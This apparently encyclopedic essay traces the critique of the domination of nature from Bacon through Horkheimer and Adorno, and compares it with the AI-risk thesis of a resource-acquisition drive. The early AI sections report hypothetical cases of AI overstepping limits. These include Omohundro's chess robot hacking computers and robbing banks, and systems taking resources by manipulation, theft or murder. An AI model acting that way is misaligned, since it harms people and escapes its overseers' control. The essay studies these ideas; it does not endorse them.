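# Domination of nature and the drive to acquire resources, from Bacon to AI risk theory

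## The question and the terms needed to follow it

The domination of nature, a theme in social philosophy, is the effort to control the non-human world, and human impulses along with it, as material for human purposes. The resource-acquisition drive is a thesis in the theory of artificial intelligence (AI) that goal-seeking systems tend to gather matter, energy, space, computation and money. German social theorists wrote the best-known criticism of the domination of nature in the 1940s, and the AI thesis dates from 2007. The two groups of writers reached a similar conclusion, that reasoning in the service of a purpose tends to bring everything within reach under its control, but they give different reasons for it. If the tendency comes from how particular societies arrange property and work, other arrangements might avoid it, but if it comes from having goals at all, no reform of society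 would be enough, and even a machine built by a very kind society might show it.

In *The Concept of Enlightenment*, the opening chapter of *Dialectic of Enlightenment* (1947), Max Horkheimer and Theodor Adorno wrote that people study nature only to gain complete power over "both it and human beings". They listed the radio, the dive bomber and remote control among the products of such knowledge. Their subject was human civilisation, above all the modern West.

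In *Rational agents have universal drives*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2013) described a robot whose only goal is to win as many games of chess as possible against good players. The robot needs computing power, and money would buy it chess books and tutors. Omohundro reasoned that it would therefore plan to get more of both, and that its plans might include breaking into computers and robbing banks, because nothing in its goal counts against theft. The robot has a goal and the ability to plan, but no class interest, upbringing or fear of nature.

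### The Frankfurt School and the early AI risk writers

The Frankfurt School takes its name from the Institute for Social Research in Frankfurt, founded in 1923. In 1931 its new director, Horkheimer, set out a programme that combined philosophy with psychology, economics and the study of culture. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Critical Theory (Frankfurt School)* (2023), the group worked in the Marxist tradition, but German workers, whom Marx had expected to make a revolution, would soon embrace fascism. To explain this, the group drew on Freud and on the sociologist Max Weber's account of how means-end reasoning spreads as bureaucracy grows. Most members were Jewish. After the Nazis closed the institute, Horkheimer re-established it at Columbia University in 1934, and in 1941 he and Adorno moved it to Los Angeles. Beyond scholarship, the group aimed to help people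 free themselves from every form of domination. Herbert Marcuse belonged to the same generation, and William Leiss took up the argument about nature in the 1970s.

The writers on AI risk had a worry closer to engineering. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued against the assumption that AI systems with harmless goals will be harmless. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) developed the idea more carefully in *The Superintelligent Will*, where he asked how anyone could predict the behavior of a machine that reasons far better than any human. People might predict it from the goal its designers gave it or, if the machine copied a human brain, from human motives. Failing that, Bostrom proposed looking for things that would be useful to the machine whatever its goal. He needed such a method because he thought almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal, so a brilliant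 machine might have no goal except counting the grains of sand on one island.

The AI writers do not seem to have taken the idea from the Frankfurt School. *The Superintelligent Will* lists 22 references, none by Horkheimer, Adorno, Marcuse or Leiss. The closest is *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) by the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, who drew explicitly on Horkheimer and declared himself an opponent of the "imperialism" of instrumental reason, as Sarasin (2022) points out in *Schlecht gealtert*. The connection is weak, however, because Bostrom cites the book only for ELIZA, Weizenbaum's early conversation program, as a very simple system that people may credit with a mind. Bostrom's keywords include "instrumental reason", but he means a reason that an agent has for doing something because it serves a goal, whereas Horkheimer meant a whole way of thinking. Omohundro started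 from microeconomics, particularly von Neumann's theory, according to LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives*.

The two arguments seem to have similar conclusions but separate origins, though one bibliography is not a full record of what every author had read. If they are independent, their agreement is slightly stronger evidence for the conclusion than if one were borrowed from the other, but both could still contain the same mistake.

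### Reason and goals

An *agent* is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, whether a person, a firm or a machine. A *final goal* is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an *instrumental goal* is something it wants because it helps to reach something else. If a woman saves up for a train ticket to see her sister, the visit is her final goal and the ticket is an instrumental one. An instrumental goal can become a final one over time, as when people who began saving for a purpose end up wanting the money itself.

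*Instrumental reason* is reason used only to find effective means to ends it does not examine. Someone can work out the fastest way to a promotion and never ask whether the job is worth having. Horkheimer (1947), in *Eclipse of Reason*, also called this subjective reason, and defined it as the ability to work out how likely things are and so match "the right means with a given end". He contrasted it with objective reason, an older conception he found in Plato and Aristotle, which holds that the world itself has a rational order by which thinking can judge ends. He thought the move away from objective reason had political consequences. If reason cannot rank ends, a powerful group that would gain from a dictatorship has no rational ground for holding back, except the risk to its own interests.

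Bostrom's working definition of intelligence, "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general", is close to Horkheimer's subjective reason. He adopts it because it is the most useful one for predicting what a system will do. He leaves open whether a fully rational agent would need something more, but notes that a machine could greatly influence the world without it. Bostrom therefore takes as a starting assumption roughly what Horkheimer considers a loss that developed historically.

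Economists and AI researchers often write an agent's goals down as a *utility function*, a rule that gives each possible outcome a number showing how much the agent prefers it. Because outcomes are uncertain, the standard theory tells the agent to choose the action with the highest expected utility:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

Here P(o | a) is the probability of outcome o if the agent takes action a, U(o) is the number assigned to that outcome, and the sum is over all outcomes. For example, a commuter might give 10 to arriving on time and dry, 6 to arriving on time and wet, and 0 to arriving late. If there is an even chance of rain and cycling always gets her there on time, cycling scores 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 6 = 8. The bus keeps her dry but runs late three days in ten, so it scores 0.7 × 10 = 7, and she chooses to cycle. The sum gives no weight to anything the function leaves out, so if no outcome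 on her list mentions pedestrians, the calculation gives her no reason to avoid hitting them unless a collision would make her late. The same kind of calculation leads the chess robot to the bank.

A *satiable goal* is one that a finite amount of resources can satisfy completely, such as filling a bathtub. Owning more books than one's neighbour is not satiable if the neighbour keeps buying more. It can be hard to tell whether a goal is satiable. Bostrom gives the example of a machine whose goal is to make 32 paperclips. If the machine maximises expected utility, it could keep using resources to check that there really are 32, since each further check might make success slightly more certain. Bostrom adds that this requires acquiring the resources to have no relevant downside for the machine.

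*Instrumental convergence* is the claim that agents with very different final goals would share many instrumental goals. A concert pianist and a smuggler, for example, both have reason to stay healthy and save some money. Omohundro used the term *resource-acquisition drive* for one such shared goal, the tendency of goal-seeking systems to gather matter, energy, space, computation and money unless something counteracts it. He compared it to the drives of humans and animals. Bostrom found the word "drive" unhelpful because it suggests an inner urge. He observed that nobody has a drive to fill in a tax return, yet people with all sorts of aims do it to avoid trouble that would interfere with those aims.

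Filing a tax return is a convergent goal only where there is a tax office. Agents can converge on a goal because of what pursuing goals involves, or because of the institutions they all live under, and we cannot tell which from the convergence alone.

### Using nature, controlling it without limit, controlling people

*Domination of nature* means controlling the non-human world and human impulses, and treating both as material for human purposes. Horkheimer calls this "mastery of nature" in *Critique of Instrumental Reason* (2012 edition), where he complains that it "has not brought man to self-realization". The definition includes impulses because people are part of nature too. A clerk who trains himself to ignore hunger and tiredness until the day's work is done is controlling nature in himself.

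*Domination of people* is power that some people have over others who cannot effectively check it. An employer who can dismiss anyone on a whim, in a town with no other work and no labour court, has this power. A manager whose staff can appeal to an independent panel has authority over them but does not dominate them in this sense.

Using nature, controlling it without limit and controlling people are different things, though it is easy to slide from one to the next. Villagers who fish in a river and drink from it are using nature, as every living thing must. An authority that dams the river, straightens it and moves on to the next one, until all the water in the region runs according to plan, is heading for control without limit. If the authority can also cut off the water of any household that votes against it, and the household has nowhere to complain, it dominates people. Unlimited control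 of nature and domination of people can each occur without the other. A prison governor may dominate the inmates without controlling nature. Bostrom describes a machine that sends self-copying probes across much of the observable universe, on the assumption that no intelligent life is there. The machine would control nature on a vast scale without dominating anyone there.

Horkheimer and Adorno link the domination of nature to rule over people. They argue that a lord can keep his distance from things because servants and herdsmen handle them for him. The AI argument involves people because they own resources or are made of them. Omohundro listed trade, manipulation, theft, domination and murder as ways a system might take what others have, though trade at least gives the other party a say. Bostrom observed in a footnote that human beings might be threats to a machine and "certainly constitute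 physical resources". An agent that would benefit from more resources dominates others only if it has an unlimited use for resources, or at least a use for those that other people hold, prefers taking them to bargaining for them, and cannot be stopped by the others.

### Contingent, structural and conditional claims

The *contingent claim* is that domination depends on social arrangements that could have been different, such as who owns the land or whether firms must grow to survive. The *structural claim* is that domination follows from pursuing goals at all, whatever the society or agent. Omohundro (2008) came close to making the structural claim when he traced the harmful behaviour of future AI systems to the "intrinsic nature of goal driven systems".

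There is also a *conditional claim*, that domination follows from goals only under certain conditions. Omohundro's shortest version of his argument, in Self-Aware Systems' *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), includes such a condition. A player who wants to be good at chess should try to acquire resources if they would improve his game. The argument gives no reason to acquire resources that don't help. Bostrom named broader conditions. Expansion may often not be worth the effort for an agent that lacks easy ways to reach new resources or turn them into something useful, and the same may hold for an agent among rivals of similar power.

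If the conditions are things like property law or competition between firms, the conditional claim becomes a version of the contingent one. If they are physical facts, such as the distance between stars or the energy a probe needs, no political reform would remove them. Many cases will involve both kinds of condition. The chess robot needs computing power regardless of human institutions, but it can rob a bank only because people have created banks.

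The schools also don't divide neatly into structural and contingent. Horkheimer and Adorno define enlightenment in the widest sense, as the advance of thought, and trace it to Homer, which sounds structural. They also tie abstract thinking to fixed property and command over others' labour, which sounds contingent. Omohundro describes his drives as universal, then recommends cooperative goals and enforceable laws to restrain them.

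The two claims need different evidence. The contingent claim can be tested by comparing societies. It would gain support if two peoples had similar tools and needs but different institutions, and only one kept extending its control over nature. It would also gain support if a society's institutions changed first and its treatment of nature changed afterwards. If every society that could expand its control did so, however it was organised, the claim would be weakened. Even then, history alone could not establish the structural claim, since nearly all human beings have lived in some society and have wanted what people in societies want. Bostrom himself attributes much human accumulation to social concerns such as status, mates, friends and influence.

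The structural claim needs an argument that mentions no particular institution, ideally a proof that most goals favour gathering resources in most environments. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares found the earlier arguments intuitively compelling but mainly philosophical, and offered a formal model. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow supposed that an agent's desires are drawn at random and used decision theory to work out which choices the agent would lean towards. Work of this kind depends heavily on what counts as a typical goal. An agent whose only goal is to use as few resources as possible would refute the claim that all goals favour gathering resources, but not the claim that nearly all do. Such proofs also concern what an agent has reason to do, so experiments are needed to find out whether a given system does it.

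One would test the conditional claim by holding the goal fixed and changing one circumstance at a time, for example by adding a rival, raising the price of resources, or introducing a law with real penalties. If acquisition rises and falls with the circumstance, that supports the conditional claim, and if it continues unchanged, that supports the structural claim. Experimenters can run this test on simulated agents and AI systems, while historians have to look for past cases where one circumstance changed and the goal did not. The conditional claim is also the easiest to defend against contrary evidence, because a defender can always add another condition afterwards, so its defenders need to name their conditions before they look at the results.

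## Francis Bacon's case for human command over nature, 1592–1627, and the dispute over it

Francis Bacon (1561–1626), an English lawyer who became Lord Chancellor under James I, worked for more than thirty years on a plan to rebuild the sciences so that they would give people power over nature. Kant and other Enlightenment philosophers admired him for it. According to The New York Review of Books, Martin Heidegger and the Frankfurt School blamed him in the twentieth century for treating science and technology as the same thing. Bacon foresaw that people might misuse the power he promised them, and he responded briefly to that concern.

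### Commanding nature by obeying it

Around 1592 Bacon wrote a short piece in praise of knowledge, which Horkheimer and Adorno quote at length on the first page of *The Concept of Enlightenment*. He wrote that human sovereignty "lieth hid in knowledge", which holds things that kings cannot buy or take by force and that their spies and sailors cannot find. In his view, people governed nature only in their opinions and were its slaves in practice, but they would command it in action if they let it lead them when they invented things.

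In *Novum Organum* (1620), the book that explains his method, Bacon wrote that "we cannot command nature except by obeying her". He meant that people must find out which causes produce which effects, and then use those causes. For example, a miller who knows how water falls can use a stream to grind corn by putting a wheel in its way.

Bacon's example is a man who wants to give silver the yellow colour of gold. The man would want a rule that never fails, doesn't depend on particular tools he may not have, and starts from something easier than the result he is after. Bacon argued that such a rule would be the same as a correct account of what yellowness is. He called this the "form" of yellowness, the law behind the property, which is present whenever the property is present and absent whenever it is absent. Someone who knew the forms of yellowness, weight, ductility and gold's other properties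 could try to unite those properties in one body, and so make gold. The chemistry was wrong, but the example shows why Bacon thought that explaining a thing and being able to produce it were nearly the same achievement.

Bacon's defenders can point to the modesty in this. In the first aphorism of the method, in Basil Montagu's translation of *The Great Instauration*, Bacon calls man "the minister and interpreter of nature", who can do and understand only as much as he has observed. He also accepted that people could study the heavenly bodies but not change them. Yet the obedience concerns only means. People choose the effect they want and obey nature only in how they produce it, as a burglar studies a lock in order to open it.

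### What the power was for

Bacon called his whole plan *The Great Instauration*. It had six parts, and *Novum Organum* was the second. In the preface to the *Instauration* (*The Works of Francis Bacon*, vol. 4), he asked readers to seek knowledge "for the benefit and use of life", rather than for pleasure, winning arguments, superiority to others, profit, fame or power. He also asked them to govern it in charity, the Christian love of one's neighbour. He added that the angels fell through lust for power and man through lust for knowledge, but that nobody can have too much charity.

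Bacon also had to answer readers who feared that prying into nature would repeat Adam's sin. He replied that the natural knowledge by which Adam named the animals was innocent, and that Adam sinned by wanting to judge good and evil for himself and so make his own laws. Bacon thus cleared natural science of blame, but he also left the question of what it should aim at to religion. His science is therefore close to instrumental reason by design, since it finds only the means to ends set elsewhere. He could accept this because he believed that religion had the authority to set those ends and that people would listen to it.

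The preface and the plan that follows it contain a lot of military language, but Bacon did not direct it at people. He proposed to enter the unexplored regions of knowledge like a general who means to take possession of them. He complained that the ordinary logic of the universities served to overcome an opponent in argument, whereas his own would "command nature in action". He also blamed earlier experimenters for seeking useful results too early. They wanted "experiments of Fruit" when they should have started with "experiments of Light", following the example of God, who spent the first day of creation on light alone.

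Bacon's *New Atlantis*, a fable published in 1627, after his death, describes an institution to carry out the plan. Salomon's House, also called the College of the Six Days' Works, stands on a remote island, where its fellows study what God has made and use what they learn to produce new goods and medicines. Discover's *Everybody Hates Francis Bacon, Part I* mentions its pens, cages and ovens, and the secret missions its members undertake around the globe to collect material. The fellows decide among themselves which discoveries to publish. They swear an oath to conceal the rest, and they keep some even from the state.

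Bacon came closer here than anywhere else to describing how a society might control its new powers, and he gave that control to the people who had made the discoveries. Nothing goes wrong in the story because the fellows are pious and kind. If they were not, the islanders could hardly object to the use of an invention they had never heard of. The fellows therefore dominate the islanders, even if they never abuse their power.

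### The three ambitions

Bacon compared power over things with power over people most directly in aphorism 129 of the first book of *Novum Organum*. He began by ranking inventors above statesmen. He argued that political improvements help one place for a few generations and seldom come without violence, while a discovery can help everyone for all time and harms nobody. He thought the ancients agreed, since they honoured inventors as gods and the founders of cities only as heroes.

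Bacon then graded three kinds of ambition. He called the desire to increase one's own power within one's country vulgar and degenerate. He thought the desire to increase one's country's power over the rest of mankind had more dignity but was just as covetous. He considered the effort to extend "the power and dominion of the human race itself over the universe" the most wholesome and noble of the three, if it could be called ambition at all.

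Bacon presented command of nature as an alternative to ruling people, and the idea is reasonable. When a prince takes a province from his neighbour, the neighbour loses it, but if both learn to drain marshes, both can have more land. People could then get more without taking it from anyone. Anyone who believes that dominating nature and dominating people are a single project has to explain why this alternative fails.

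Part of an explanation is in the same aphorism. Bacon's examples of great discoveries were printing, gunpowder and the magnet, and he credited gunpowder with changing warfare throughout the world. This is hard to reconcile with his statement a few paragraphs earlier that discoveries bring no harm or sorrow to anyone. He also compared life in the most civilised province of Europe with life in the "wildest and most barbarous districts of New India", and thought the difference great enough to justify the saying that man is a god to man. He attributed the difference to the arts, not to soil, climate or race. He was thinking of the help that people with better arts could give to others, but people with that advantage are also well placed to rule the others.

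The phrase "the human race itself" raises a further difficulty, because the human race does not own cannon or decide where to point them. Some people get a new power before others, and they already have ambitions of the two lower kinds. A king may pay for research into metals because he wants better guns, and the research will still extend humanity's power over things. Bacon's grading of motives may well be right, but we can't infer from it who will hold the power once it exists.

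### "Sound reason and true religion"

At the end of the aphorism, Bacon himself raised the objection that people will use the arts and sciences for wicked or luxurious purposes. He answered that the same is true of intelligence, courage, strength, beauty, wealth and even light. He wrote that the human race should recover the right over nature that God gave it, and that "sound reason and true religion" would govern how it used the power.

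Bacon's comparison with courage and strength shows that science is not unusual in being open to misuse, and that banning everything that can be misused would leave people with very little. It does not show that the danger stays the same as the power grows. People can combine their strength to stop one strong man after he has hurt a few of them, but that strength is no check on a government that alone possesses artillery. Bacon's defense therefore depends mostly on his assurance that reason and religion will govern how the power is used.

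Bacon's account of method does not depend on this assurance, because causes work in the same way for good and bad people. Without the assurance, discoveries could still benefit everyone, but he loses his grounds for concluding that more power will leave humanity better off, or that command of nature will stay separate from rule over people. Reason alone cannot easily replace it, at least on Bacon's account of the Fall, which treats the wish to judge good and evil for oneself as the original sin. If religion stops setting the ends, or if people disagree about which religion is true, as Europeans violently did in 1620, his science still gives people new powers, but nobody has the agreed authority to say what they should be used for. William Leiss returned to this problem in the 1970s.

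*Empire of science*, a religious critique in First Things, grants that Bacon took the idea of human dominion from the Bible, but calls his optimism about how people would use it "not biblical at all". That is a fair criticism of the aphorism but a little unfair to Bacon, whose preface of the same year warned that lust for power had ruined even the angels. The preface also urged scholars to be charitable, though such a warning restrains only those who accept it.

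In Bacon's view, whether command of nature turns into domination of people depends on the character and faith of those who hold the power. His view is closer to the contingent claim than to the structural one. But he expected God and reason to supply the favourable circumstances, so he described almost no laws or institutions that might produce them.

### Did Bacon want to torture nature?

Much of the modern argument about Bacon concerns his metaphors. In *The Death of Nature* (1980), the American historian Carolyn Merchant argued that he took much of his imagery from the courtroom, and that it "treats nature as a female to be tortured through mechanical inventions", which reminded her strongly of witch trials. She defended and adjusted this argument in *The Scientific Revolution and The Death of Nature* (2006). She agreed that Bacon never used the phrase "torture nature" and said she had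 not claimed that he did. But she maintained that he wanted to extract truths from nature by constraint and force, and that his language made the control of nature seem legitimate.

The passage at the centre of the dispute comes from *The Advancement of Learning* (1605), which Bacon expanded in Latin in 1623. He advised readers to follow nature and, as it were, hound her in her wanderings, so that they could later lead her to the same place again. He then recommended that natural history include well-attested reports of sorcery and witchcraft. He told James I that people seeking the truth should not hesitate to look into such matters, "as your Majesty hath shewed in your own example".

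James's example can be read in two ways. Alan Soble, in *In Defense of Bacon*, thought Bacon was praising the king's willingness to study even a subject as unsavory as witchcraft, on the principle that everything in nature deserves study. He also objected that Merchant had cut some words from the passage, including Bacon's remark that nobody yet knew how far supposedly magical effects had natural causes. Merchant printed the missing words in 2006 and replied that they did not change Bacon's aim of hounding nature and disclosing its secrets. James had done more than study witches. According to a tract of 1591, officials brought Agnis Sampson before him for questioning because she was suspected of helping to raise a storm against his ship, and when she would not confess, they searched her body for the devil's mark.

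Merchant's evidence about James is grim and relevant, but Soble's reading fits the sentence better. Bacon was discussing which reports to admit into a natural history, and his reason for admitting them was that they might throw light on nature. The versions that Merchant sets side by side also differ in tone. Writing in English in 1605, Bacon referred only to "entering into these things". The phrase about penetrating into "holes and corners", which some critics read sexually, translates the Latin of 1623.

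Scholars also disagree about the word "vexation". Bacon held that nature gives up its secrets more readily under the "vexations of art", meaning experiments, than when it goes its own way. He compared matter to Proteus, the old man of the sea in Greek myth, who changes shape to escape anyone who seizes him but gives true answers if his captor holds on. Peter Pesic, in *Wrestling With Proteus* (1999), argued that the story shows a heroic struggle between two parties, with no helpless victim, and that vexation tests and purifies the scientist as well as nature. The famous phrase about putting nature on the rack is not Bacon's. Nieves Mathews, following Pesic, traced it in *Is Bacon to blame for the evils of our polluted age?* to the philosopher Leibniz, who wrote it in 1696 in praise of Bacon.

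In 2008 Brian Vickers added linguistic arguments, which Merchant (2012) quotes and disputes in *Francis Bacon and the ‘vexations of art’*. Vickers thought that Bacon could hardly have avoided calling nature "she", because the Latin noun *natura* is feminine. He also denied that the Latin for "hounding" implies violence, since it refers to footprints and a keen sense of smell. Merchant replied that Vickers had overlooked the verb, which can mean to pursue with hostile intent, and that Bacon had chosen the word "hounding" in English in 1605. Bacon also called nature "her" in that English text, where grammar did not require it, so the gender of the Latin noun explains less than Vickers thought.

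Pesic (2008), in *Proteus Rebound*, objected that Merchant still traced the experimental method to "human torture transferred onto nature", even though she had given up the claim that Bacon advocated torture. He thought she ignored Bacon's doubts about witchcraft, and he found no programme of abusing nature in the writings of Bacon's successors.

By 2012 Merchant had taken a more cautious position. She accepted that nobody may ever know for certain what Bacon meant by vexation, and argued only that the word deserves a "robust, interventionist meaning". She had good evidence. Many translators since the seventeenth century have rendered it as torment or torture, and in the Latin Bible that Catholics used it means something like tribulation. In Bacon's telling, anyone who wants help from Proteus must first handcuff him and then chain him, so the struggle that Pesic calls "mutual" is rather one-sided.

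The physical processes Bacon described were often much tamer than the metaphor. In one passage that Merchant cites, he explained that when people work on a substance, part of it usually escapes, as when a liquid boils away, or separates, as cream does from milk. To change a substance deeply, the experimenter must vex it while preventing both. Matter suffers real constraint, he wrote, only when "every way of escape is cut off". He was describing a closed vessel, though the wording sounds like an interrogation.

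It seems fair to conclude that Bacon recommended force but not torture. His metaphors matter less to the wider question than the intensity of the dispute suggests, because he said plainly that he wanted human dominion over the universe, and he would have wanted it just as much if he had described experiments in gentler terms. The imagery matters for a narrower question, which is whether people modelled their control of nature on the control that some of them already had over others. If they did, the contingent claim gains some support, because a society with different courts and a different treatment of women might have imagined science differently. In the social part of her argument, Merchant was careful to claim only that drained fens, large waterwheels and early capitalism made the idea of nature as a machine more plausible to people at the time, not that they caused it.

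### What Horkheimer and Adorno quote, and what they leave out

Horkheimer and Adorno treat Bacon as an early spokesman for the kind of thinking they criticise, but they are fairer to him than their tone suggests. In *The Concept of Enlightenment* they report his hope that systematic knowledge would escape the influence of wealth and power. They also show his humane purpose by quoting his description of the goal of knowledge as the "better endowment and help of man's life". They call his "happy match" between the mind and the nature of things a patriarchal marriage, a reading that anticipates Merchant's by more than thirty years. Merchant notes that Horkheimer also used the Proteus passage in *Eclipse of Reason*.

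But the first ten pages of their chapter, which contain all these quotations from Bacon, mention neither the three ambitions nor the preface on charity. The omission is serious because they claim in the same pages that people study nature only to dominate it and one another. Bacon had called the desire to rule other people degenerate in one form and covetous in another. Their longest quotation from him also dates from about 1592, some 28 years before the works in which he discussed the purpose of the new power and the danger of misusing it. They came close to the relevant passage, since the radio, dive bomber and remote control on their list are modern versions of printing, artillery and the compass, the three discoveries he praised just before he ranked the ambitions.

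They also write that this kind of knowledge does not aim at "the joy of understanding". That may be defensible as a description of industrial research in the 1940s, but it is wrong, or at best half right, about Bacon. He did compare knowledge that merely satisfies the mind to a courtesan, and they quote the comparison. But in the aphorism on the ambitions he wrote that seeing things as they are is worth more in itself than everything people get from inventions. Elsewhere in *Novum Organum* he valued practical results more as "pledges of truth" than for the comforts they bring.

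Their argument would have survived a fuller account of Bacon, and parts of that account would have supported it. Bacon expected his method to cover ethics and politics as well as heat and light, and he planned tables of observations on anger, fear and shame. That is much better evidence for a link between studying nature and managing people than anything they quote from him in those pages. The aphorism on the ambitions would also have helped them, because it mentions gunpowder and includes the unsupported promise about reason and religion. But if they had considered that aphorism, they could not have treated Bacon as a man who simply wanted domination of every kind. They would have had to argue that he sincerely wanted power over things to replace power over people, and that it could not do so.

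## Horkheimer and Adorno's argument that mastering nature means mastering people, 1935–1947

In the 1930s Horkheimer held a Marxist version of Bacon's hope. He thought people could master nature for everyone's benefit once they had abolished social classes, and he blamed class conflict for the harm technology had done so far. By 1944 he and Adorno were arguing that the mastery of nature and the mastery of people had grown up together, and that thinking had contributed to both. Their position is hard to classify because they sometimes write as if domination were inescapable and elsewhere blame a particular kind of society for it.

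### Mastery of nature as a socialist aim

Karl Marx held that every society must struggle with nature and that only the social arrangements for doing so could change. In the third volume of *Capital*, which Friedrich Engels published in 1894 after Marx's death, Marx wrote that civilised people must wrestle with nature to meet their needs just as "the savage" must, however they organise production. Their needs grow as they develop, but so do their means of meeting them. He thought freedom in production could only mean that the producers regulate their dealings with nature rationally and under common control, instead of letting nature rule them as a blind force. The true realm of freedom, in which people develop their abilities for their own sake, begins in his view beyond necessary work but always depends on it.

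Engels shared this view, writing that people would become the real masters of nature when they became masters of their own social organisation. But in *Dialectics of Nature* he warned them not to flatter themselves about their conquests, because nature "takes its revenge on us" for each one. A conquest first brings the results people expected, then unforeseen ones that often cancel the first. For example, a village that clears the forest from a hillside gets new fields in the first year but may lose its springs and topsoil by the tenth. Engels concluded that people belong to nature and do not rule it as a conqueror rules a foreign people. Their advantage over other creatures is that they can learn nature's laws and apply them correctly. On this account the harm comes mostly from ignorance, so better knowledge should reduce it.

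In *The Cunning of Unreason and Nature's Revolt*, the historian Helen Denham (1997) compares these passages with Horkheimer's early essays, which follow them closely. In 1935 Horkheimer wrote that having power over something includes deciding for oneself how to use it. By that standard nobody yet had power over nature, because individuals, groups and nations were using their control of it against one another, without any common plan. In 1937, in *Traditional and Critical Theory*, he listed unemployment, economic crises, militarisation and terrorist regimes among the results. He thought these happened because opposed interests held the means of mastering nature, not because technology was lacking. He thought a better society would continue the struggle to master nature in an organised way, although some of nature would always remain unmastered.

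Suppose that two companies own opposite banks of a river, and each pumps out as much water as it can before the other does. The river runs dry because the companies compete, not because they have pumps. A single authority that answered to everyone who drank the water could use the same pumps and leave enough in the river. Horkheimer's early essays make the contingent claim in this fairly simple form. They also imply that a society without classes would use its power over nature well.

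### Horkheimer's change of view, around 1940

Horkheimer first took a different position in *The End of Reason*, an essay published in 1942. He agreed with the idealist philosophers that reason frees people from "the fetters of nature", but held that this entitles them to comprehend nature, not to dominate it. Denham dates the essay to 1940 because Horkheimer wrote it as part of a tribute to the critic Walter Benjamin, who killed himself that year while fleeing the fascists. She places the wider change in Horkheimer's thinking between 1938 and 1942, so 1940 is a reasonable but not firm date for that change.

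Most of the essay is about what instrumental reason had become under fascism. When dictators appeal to reason, Horkheimer wrote, they mean that they have the most tanks, that they were rational enough to build them, and that other people should be rational enough to give in. He objected that this is good advice by the standard of self-preservation, since someone who asks only how to survive will obey whoever is strongest. He added that self-preservation had lost its "self", because people who adapt completely to survive no longer have a character or a future of their own to preserve.

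Denham quotes the historian Wolf Schäfer, who distinguishes the fairly orthodox Marxist Horkheimer of the 1930s from a later, disenchanted one, haunted by the thought that Stalinism might be the future of fascism. Denham thinks the break was smaller. In her view, Horkheimer had only ever approved of mastering nature in a socialist future, which he had stopped expecting by 1940. Afterwards he condemned the degree of control and the scale of destruction without any humane purpose, but not every human alteration of nature.

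Denham's reading fits the 1935 essay, where the complaint was already that people used their control of nature for destructive ends. It explains the new sentence less well, because if reason entitles people only to comprehend nature, a classless society has no more right to dominate nature than any other society.

Horkheimer and his colleagues also changed their view of what people needed to be freed from. The Institute for Social Ecology's *Redeeming Reason* (1998), an essay defending Horkheimer and Adorno, calls this a shift from exploitation to domination. In the 1930s the group had put economic exploitation first. By the early 1940s it was equally concerned with power in private life, people's power over their own impulses, and power over nature. A revolution that changed only who owned the factories would leave much of this domination in place.

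### How the first chapter gets from nature to people

Horkheimer and Adorno (1947), in *Dialectic of Enlightenment*, wanted to explain why humanity was "sinking into a new kind of barbarism" when it had the means to live decently. They had begun the book by 1942, dictating long stretches together, and finished most of it in 1944. The first chapter is the theoretical basis for the rest. They summed up its critical part in two theses, that myth is already enlightenment and that enlightenment turns back into myth. The chapter often returns to the same point, but one can put its steps in order.

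Horkheimer and Adorno's argument starts from the fear that early human beings felt among natural forces far stronger than they were. *The Concept of Enlightenment* suggests that people cried out at whatever was unfamiliar, and that the cry became its name. It connects this with *mana*, the anthropologists' term for a power that people sense in certain places and things. Naming thunder and telling a story about who throws it makes it less strange, though no less dangerous. Because such a story is already an explanation, Horkheimer and Adorno count myth as an early form of enlightenment. Science continues the effort to explain nature and destroys the myths in the process. They call enlightenment "mythical fear radicalized" because they think people now believe themselves free of fear only when nothing is left unknown.

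If Horkheimer and Adorno are right, fear explains why control of nature has no obvious stopping point. A farmer who wants grain can stop when the barn is full, but someone who cannot bear the unknown has to continue until nothing unknown is left.

Horkheimer and Adorno also argue that people distance themselves from the things they control. A shaman directs his rites at a particular wind, a particular snake or the demon in a particular sick person, and works by imitation. A scientist treats a laboratory rabbit as a specimen that any other rabbit could replace. They trace this detachment to social rank. A landowner like Odysseus does not herd his own pigs, so he can think about pigs in general, and they conclude that general ideas rest on "the foundation of power in reality".

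Horkheimer and Adorno described concepts as tools. A concept stays fixed while situations change, as a hammer stays the same from one job to the next, and it picks out the features of things that people can use. The concept of a cubic metre of timber, for example, lets a forester compare and sell thousands of trees he has never seen, and it leaves out whatever does not affect the sale. Horkheimer and Adorno did not imagine that anyone could think without such tools. They wrote that people deceive themselves whenever they deny that thinking separates them from things.

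When people handle everything in this way, nature starts to look like a single uniform material, a mere "substrate of domination". Horkheimer and Adorno compare enlightenment's knowledge of things to a dictator's knowledge of people, which extends only as far as he can manipulate them. The comparison goes too far, since astronomers know a great deal about stars they cannot move. But a description made for use does leave out what is useless, and people can easily forget the omission.

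In Horkheimer and Adorno's account, the purpose of all this control is self-preservation. Enlightened thinkers dismissed one traditional purpose after another as superstition, until self-preservation was the only one that needed no defence. Horkheimer and Adorno quote Spinoza's statement that the effort to preserve oneself is the first and only basis of virtue, and they call it the true maxim of Western civilisation. By this maxim, worship, idle pleasure and impulse become suspect because they do not help people stay alive.

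In Horkheimer and Adorno's account, mastering nature comes to involve mastering people through the division of labour. A group survives better if its members divide the work, but whoever directs the work can then pass off his own interest as the interest of the whole. A labourer who refuses an order opposes both the employer and everyone else whose living depends on the work. What the few do to everyone therefore looks, they write, like "the subduing of individuals by the many". A nomadic hunter still took part in influencing nature himself, and might disguise himself as the animal he was stalking. Later, one class dealt with the spirits and another obeyed.

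The preface describes a simpler mechanism that does not depend on any theory of magic. Rising productivity makes a more just world possible, but it also gives the groups that control the machinery a disproportionate advantage over everyone else. A mill owner with a steam engine can get more cloth from each worker and can also outlast the workers in a strike.

Finally, people have to control themselves. Horkheimer and Adorno write that humanity did itself "terrible injuries" before there could be a self that stays the same and pursues its purposes, and that something of this happens again in every childhood. Horkheimer made the same connection in *Eclipse of Reason*, based on his 1944 lectures at Columbia University. In the passage Denham quotes, he writes that everyone has to take part in subjugating external nature and "in order to do so must subjugate nature in himself".

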